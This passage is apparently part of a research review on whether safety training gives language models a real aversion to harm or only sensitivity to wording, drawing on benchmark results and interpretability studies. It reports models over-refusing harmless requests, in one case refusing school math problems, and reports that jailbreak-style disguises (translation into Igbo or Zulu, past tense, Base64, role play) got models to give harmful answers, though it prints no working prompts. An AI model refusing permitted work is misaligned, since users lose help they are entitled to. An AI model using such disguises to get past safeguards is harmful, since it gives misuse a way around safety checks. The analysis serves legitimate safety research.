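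The models in these studies are small, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, except for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models in the conference study. Nearly all of the models named here came out in 2023 or 2024. The tests need access to activations, so nobody outside the companies can run them on closed models.

Refusals may fail less often in newer open models. Neuwinger and colleagues' low failure rate for Qwen3.5-27B suggests this, but they count garbled replies as safe, while Aziz and colleagues do not. A larger model that reads Swahili well might not show the downward shift in scores at all, or it might show the shift and still refuse because its threshold is lower, and its refusal rate would be the same in both cases.

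## Whether models learned surface features or an aversion to harm

Safety training may have taught models to avoid helping with harm, or only to react to features shared by the harmful requests in their training data. If a model refuses a harmful request but complies when the request is put in an unfamiliar form, that suggests the second, but there are other possible explanations.

### Aversion to harm as a testable claim

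A model has an aversion to harm, in the sense used here, if its chance of refusing a request it understands depends on how harmful the request is and on nothing about its form. In symbols,

P(refuse | harm h, form f, understood) = r(h),

where r(h) rises with h. The form f appears on the left and drops out on the right. A model that refuses everything satisfies the equation, but its r(h) is flat, so it has no aversion to harm in particular.

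Suppose the book-club assistant refuses 90 of 100 English questions about how a novel ends and 5 of 100 other questions. If it refuses 88 and 6 in Portuguese, and can correctly summarize what each question asked, it has the aversion its developer wanted. If it refuses 40 and 6, its refusals depend on the language as well as the question. If it refuses 90 and 80, it refuses most Portuguese questions, whether or not they ask about an ending.

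The claim is only about a pattern of replies. These tests can't show whether a model feels anything when it refuses.

The actual harm, h in the equation, can also change. If the past tense turns a request into a history question, h falls, and a model with an aversion to harm should refuse less often.

### Five readings of the failures

If the assistant refuses to reveal endings when asked in the usual way but reveals one when the question takes a different form, there are at least five possible explanations.

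One possible explanation is that the model detects familiar words. In that case, the assistant refuses questions because they contain the word "ending", which the Portuguese question doesn't contain.

Under the threshold interpretation, the model detects harm in any form it can read, but it learned its cutoff for refusing from familiar forms. It would detect that the Portuguese question asks for an ending, but too weakly to refuse.

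Under the judgment interpretation, the model considers the altered request less harmful. If a reader asks how Victorian audiences reacted to a book's last chapter, the assistant may mention the ending, and may be right to do so.

One explanation is that the model does not refuse the Portuguese request because it mistakes the question for one about the opening chapter.

On the habit reading, the model has learned to refuse without any general aim behind the refusal. For example, an assistant trained not to reveal a novel's ending would open its replies to certain questions with "I can't discuss that", but would have no other tendency to withhold the ending. If a reply began differently, the assistant would go on to reveal it.

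Both readings could be true of the same model, because the wording reading is about what triggers a refusal and the habit reading is about what a refusal consists of. The table gives the predictions of each reading and, for comparison, those of a general aversion to harm, with the outcome in brackets.

| Reading | Other languages | Past and future tense | Encodings | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
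| General aversion to harm | No change in languages the model reads well (mostly held in widely spoken ones, failed in Igbo) | No change if the meaning is the same (failed, unless the meaning changed) | No change if the model can read them (failed in 2023, closer since) | Answers them (held on older tests, not on newer ones) |
| Wording | Refusals vanish, even in languages the model reads well (failed) | Refusals survive, because the alarming words remain (mostly failed) | Refusals vanish when the words are hidden (partly held) | Refuses them (partly held) |
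| Threshold | Refusals thin out, though the model still registers harm (held in small models) | Same (untested) | Same (untested) | Refuses fewer harmless requests in unfamiliar forms (failed in one study) |
| Judgment | No change (failed) | Past tense gets more answers than future (mostly held) | No change, or more refusals because of the disguise (failed in 2023) | Answers them (held on older tests, not on newer ones) |
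| Comprehension | Useless answers in badly read languages (held in small models) | No change (failed) | Garbled replies (held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed for GPT-4) | No prediction |
| Habit | Most harmful answers when the reply is also in another language (partly held) | No clear prediction | Most harmful answers when the reply is also encoded (held in 2023) | Refuses those that resemble training examples (held in small models) |

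Transfer between languages is the strongest evidence against the view that models learned only to refuse particular wording. Krasnodębska and colleagues' English-only training also removed most harmful answers in other European languages, which a detector of English words could not have done. But a multilingual model may represent an alarming word and its French translation alike, so it could still be refusing because of alarming concepts, regardless of the request's purpose.

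If this version is right, a model will also refuse harmless French requests that mention alarming things. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, a set of 8,400 alarming-looking but harmless prompts in seven languages, which could be used to test this.

The threshold reading fits the activations of small models well, but it doesn't easily explain how they respond to harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused harmless requests more often in low-resource languages, whereas they should refuse them less often if requests simply scored lower in those languages. A model that reads a language badly may score requests more erratically as well as lower, which would lead it both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

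The judgment reading fits the results on tense best. It would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered far more requests in the past tense than in the future tense, and it matches the summaries of o1's reasoning. It doesn't explain why refusals fail in Zulu, because a faithful translation is as harmful as the original.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

If models learned to refuse based on wording, they should also refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, a failure called over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to measure it. The test has 250 such safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). One safe prompt asks where to buy a can of Coke, a word that is also slang for cocaine. Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*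 (2026) explains as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning.

Current chat models have almost stopped refusing the harmless prompts in XSTest that look unsafe, but they still refuse such prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, which are newer and larger sets. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* collected one reply per prompt from six models and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests.

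| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

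These refusal rates leave out requests that a company's separate classifier blocked. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked another 16.3 percent of the StrongREJECT requests, so the model's own refusal rate of 80.8 percent understates how often the product declined.

XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train on prompts like it. Models may have learned to handle the kind of harmless prompt it contains without learning to tell harmless requests from harmful ones in general, much as GPT-4 refused harmful requests in Base64 by late 2023 but still answered them in Zulu. The gap between XSTest and the newer sets doesn't prove this, because the newer sets are deliberately difficult and some of their "harmless" labels are debatable.

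Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5 differ by 3 points on harmful requests and by 30 on FalseReject. They could be equally good at detecting harm but use different cutoffs for refusing, because lowering a cutoff that already catches nearly every harmful request mostly adds refusals of harmless ones.

Cutoffs do not explain the differences among open models, however. If they did, models that refused more harmless requests would give fewer harmful answers, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of toxic ones. The rates for Qwen2.5 7B were 0.8 and 0.16 percent. The audit's two judge models agreed well on over-refusal but much less on which answers were harmful, so the harmful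 rates are less certain.

In the same audit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B declined to reply to someone who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. The group's name alone seems to have triggered that refusal.

### Changing one word

Boyuan Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. When they replaced an unimportant word instead, refusals changed by at most 2 points.

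Changing the word did not change what the requests meant, so an aversion to harm does not explain the drop in refusals. Most of the refusals remained, however, so the word was usually not their only cause.

The researchers also added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful requests, which raised refusals by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often with the added word even though, in a separate chat, it could often name the word that didn't belong. When they added ten especially potent words to 20 harmless requests that this model almost never refused, its refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words of similar length.

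The added words are weaker evidence than the synonyms that models learned to respond to wording rather than harm. In 98.6 percent of the refusals of harmless requests, Qwen3.5-4B treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A baker might also hesitate over a question about bread that ended in a violent word, because the word could change the question's meaning.

The words that raise refusals differ from model to model. Boyuan Zhang and colleagues ranked a large vocabulary for each of eight models by how far each word pushed the model's activations toward refusal. The correlations between Qwen3.5-4B's ranking and the other seven ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. The rankings would probably be more alike if the models had all learned the same concept of harm, which suggests that each model also picked up associations from its own training data.

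### How a refusal habit could arise

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced associations between refusal and surface features to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For instance, a request for help with a video of fake customer testimonials also contains "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse the whole request may learn to refuse those harmless parts too.

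To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then reworded the harmless version in three steps, each further from the original. They took a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals others had removed and trained it to refuse the harmful requests. In one run they trained on refusals alone, and in another they gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and answers to ordinary requests a weight of 0.8. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

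| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| With some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Reduced to the general idea | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training examples, which both the wording and habit readings predict. But it still refused nearly half of the loosest versions, so the association did not depend on exact phrases.

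A refusal habit can spread much further than this. With about 22,000 everyday instructions as the harmless examples, the model went on to refuse 95.8 percent of a set of school math problems. With just 248 examples built from the harmless parts of harmful requests, it refused 1.0 percent of the math problems, though still 59.2 percent of OR-Bench-Hard, but harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent.

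A model that refuses school math has learned something other than an aversion to harm. The experiment used small models, a crude form of safety training and a keyword rule to detect refusals. It shows what training on refusals can produce, but companies train on far more varied examples.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* has evidence that supports the opposite conclusion. In 265 cases, a current chat model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and in 263 cases the chat model then answered on all four tries. If the rewriting had made no difference, this would have happened in about 29 cases.

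A model that refused based on topic alone would have kept refusing. Rewriting the requests also changed some of their words, which may explain part of the result, and the test covered only borderline requests. Still, the refusals seem to have depended largely on what an answer would let someone do, which is close to what an aversion to harm requires.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

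Much of the support for the view that refusal is a habit comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). On a test of 330 harmful requests, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B began about 96 percent of their replies with the same stock phrases. The researchers then tested the pretrained versions, which had no safety training, and began each of their replies with a short refusal phrase. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma.

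A pretrained model learns from its training text that a refusal is seldom followed by help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin. Qi and colleagues found that chat models differed from pretrained ones mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply had begun as a harmful answer, the chat models continued it more than half the time. A model with a general aversion to harm should stop when it detects that its answer is harmful.

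Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers partly remedied the problem by training a model on examples in which a reply starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which often made it more robust. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72 percent of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary their refusals and give reasons. A stated reason may not be what caused the refusal, but a model that gives different reasons for different requests is doing more than repeating a stock phrase.

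### Different training methods, different refusals

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method determines how a model refuses. They took pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B and trained each in three ways: supervised training on example replies, the same training with a written explanation of why each request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning.

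The two supervised methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones. ORPO needed paired replies, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Some of the differences between ORPO and the supervised methods may therefore come from the data.

The table gives each model's share of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it refused. Most of the StrongREJECT requests and all of the WildJailbreak requests were disguised.

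| Model and method | Harmful answers: StrongREJECT | Harmful answers: WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, plain | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, plain | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
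| Qwen, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

After plain training, Llama refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and gave harmful answers to a third of the StrongREJECT requests. Its refusals must have depended heavily on something other than harm. On StrongREJECT and XSTest, Gemma with reasoning training comes closest to an aversion to harm, as it rarely answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

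On WildJailbreak, however, the models that had learned to reason about harm did worse than the ORPO models, giving harmful answers to 37 to 45 percent of requests, compared with 3 to 22 percent. In one published example, Llama's written reasoning about harm misclassified a disguised request for misinformation as safe creative writing, and the model then complied.

The training methods also changed the models' internals in different ways. In all three models, the refusal direction after reasoning training differed most from those produced by the other methods. In Llama, the component with the largest effect on refusals after plain training was an attention head, which moves information between tokens. After reasoning training, it was a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

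Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these differences explain which disguises work on which model. After plain training, Llama was weakest against role play and similar framing. Qwen resisted these better, but under ORPO it still gave harmful answers to 11 of 60 requests (18.3 percent) in one simple encoding. The researchers consider these figures preliminary. Qwen may just be better at reading such text, since its pretrained version gave harmful answers to more than 70 percent of the requests in two encodings.

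All nine models were small, and the keyword rule used to count refusals on XSTest can overcount or undercount them. One of the Gemma models, run twice under the same conditions, switched from refusing to answering on 7 percent of a set of harmless prompts. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but the large ones show that copies of a single pretrained model can come to refuse in quite different ways, so there is probably no single answer to what safety training taught models.

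### Is safety added too late?

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training to security that engineers add after designing a system. For example, the designers of the protocol that routes traffic between internet networks did not plan for malicious operators, and false routes are still a problem. Developers likewise add safety after pretraining, which leaves models vulnerable to inputs such as encoded and translated requests.

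Developers then fix each failure as someone finds it. Williams-King and colleagues argue that this approach can't succeed because new attacks are much easier to create than new defenses. One short phrase, for example, got past the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models for 22 months. The paper compares these failures to memory errors in software, which decades of patches did not eliminate but which some programming languages prevent.

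A patch can do more in a language model than the comparison with software suggests. Fixing one software bug seldom fixes the next, but a model can generalize from the examples in a patch, as it did after the English-only training. Models can also generalize in the wrong way, as they did when training on Park and colleagues' past-tense refusals made them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

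Developers have begun to respond to the complaint that safety training comes too late. *Safety Mid-Training* adds a safety stage before instruction tuning, though still after pretraining. No published comparison seems to show whether earlier safety training makes refusals depend less on the form of a request.

### Is sensitivity to form the core problem?

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, argue that preventing every kind of jailbreak has not proved tractable, and that researchers should target one mechanism, the failure of safety to carry over between inputs with the same meaning. This makes the problem easier to study because researchers can compare each altered request with the original. They found that safety differed when they spread a request over several turns or images, or translated it.

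Their defense rewrites an input into a plainer structure before assessing it. It significantly improved refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the form of the requests had prevented refusals, but it doesn't show which reading is right. Putting a request back into a familiar form should restore refusals under all three of the wording, threshold and habit readings.

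The defense also depends on rewriting requests faithfully, which is hardest in languages like Igbo and for past-tense requests that may be real questions about history.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

People also misjudge requests phrased in unfamiliar terms. A pharmacist who would refuse a plain request for a dangerous quantity of a drug might grant the same request if it came in jargon she didn't know, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't care about her customers. It is unclear why a similar lapse should show that a model lacks an aversion to harm.

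People's willingness to help depends on how someone asks. In a 1975 field experiment described in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 50.0 percent of people agreed to a favor after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7 percent of those asked directly. Later studies found a smaller effect. The paper also tests this approach on chat models with opinion questions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. After refusing a larger version of the question, Opus 5 gave its opinion 65.8 percent of the time, up from 29.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 percent to 1.7 percent.

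The pharmacist analogy best fits the comprehension and judgment readings. She fails because she doesn't realize what the customer wants, and she would stop if she found out. In tests of models' internals, some models registered the harm in a request and answered anyway, and GPT-4 gave many harmful answers in Base64 that it would have refused to write in English. These failures look less like hers. If a person understood a harmful request and helped anyway, we would have reason to doubt how much she cared about the harm.

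### Do newer models generalize better?

Newer models make fewer mistakes on some tests, including XSTest and Neuwinger and colleagues' harmful requests in 60 languages.

Other results show less change. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that behavior changed little between generations within a family of open models. Over-refusal on a test about demographic groups rose from 6.6 percent in Llama 2 7B to 8.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12 percent. The audit attributes this similarity to each company's training objectives, though the families had too few generations for a firm statistical result. In October 2026, closed-weight models still fetched pages for harmful requests in Igbo much more often than for those in English.

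Better results don't by themselves show better generalization, because a developer can also improve them by adding more languages, tenses and encodings to the safety data. Users are safer either way, but if a model refuses in Igbo because its training included Igbo, that refusal is no evidence of how it would behave in a form the training left out.

Only tests on forms of request that developers are known to have held out of training can show whether a model learned surface features or an aversion to harm. The main example is OpenAI's experiment with encoded and non-English requests.

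### From a failed refusal to a missing disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass that survives a fall because it was packed in foam is still fragile. Similarly, a model that fails to refuse one harmful request in Hmong may still have a disposition to refuse harmful requests.

A failure shows that a model's refusals depend on form as well as harm if it meets the three conditions for mismatched generalization and the difference is larger than repeated tries would produce. The equation for a general aversion to harm is then false for that model. GPT-4's Base64 results from 2023 come close to meeting these conditions. So do the Igbo results for closed-weight models, although no native speaker checked the translations.

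A model that refuses harmful requests in 50 languages but not in Igbo may still have some aversion to harm. Its disposition to refuse has limits, and further tests are needed to find them. A failure to refuse also doesn't show that the model learned surface features, because other explanations often predict the same failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that only one of the five readings is correct and that each starts with a probability of 20 percent. A model then gives a harmful answer to a request in Zulu. Say this had a probability of 0.9 under the wording, threshold, comprehension and habit readings, and 0.2 under the judgment reading. The probability of the judgment reading drops to 0.2 ÷ 3.8, or about 5 percent. The other four each rise to about 24 percent, so they remain equally likely.

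The absence of a refusal doesn't always mean that the model complied. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier labeled many Claude replies to unsafe prompts as engaging with the request, although they directed the person to support services instead of complying. A perfect refusal score doesn't necessarily show that a model learned an aversion to harm either, because over-refusal, a separate classifier or training on the tested forms can also produce one.

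A more informative test would ask the model how it judges each request, and *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. The researchers ask a model to predict whether it will refuse a request and to rate the request's harm from 1 to 5, then send the same request in a fresh chat and record what the model does. The test set has 300 requests at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases.

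Adding translated, past-tense and encoded versions would help separate the readings. If a model rated an altered request as harmful and then answered it, that would support the threshold or habit reading. If it rated the request as harmless, that would support the judgment or comprehension reading, and asking it to summarize the request in its own words could show whether it had misjudged the request or misunderstood it. High harm ratings for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would support the wording reading. But a rating is also a reply, and a model may have learned to talk accurately about harm without that ability affecting its refusals.
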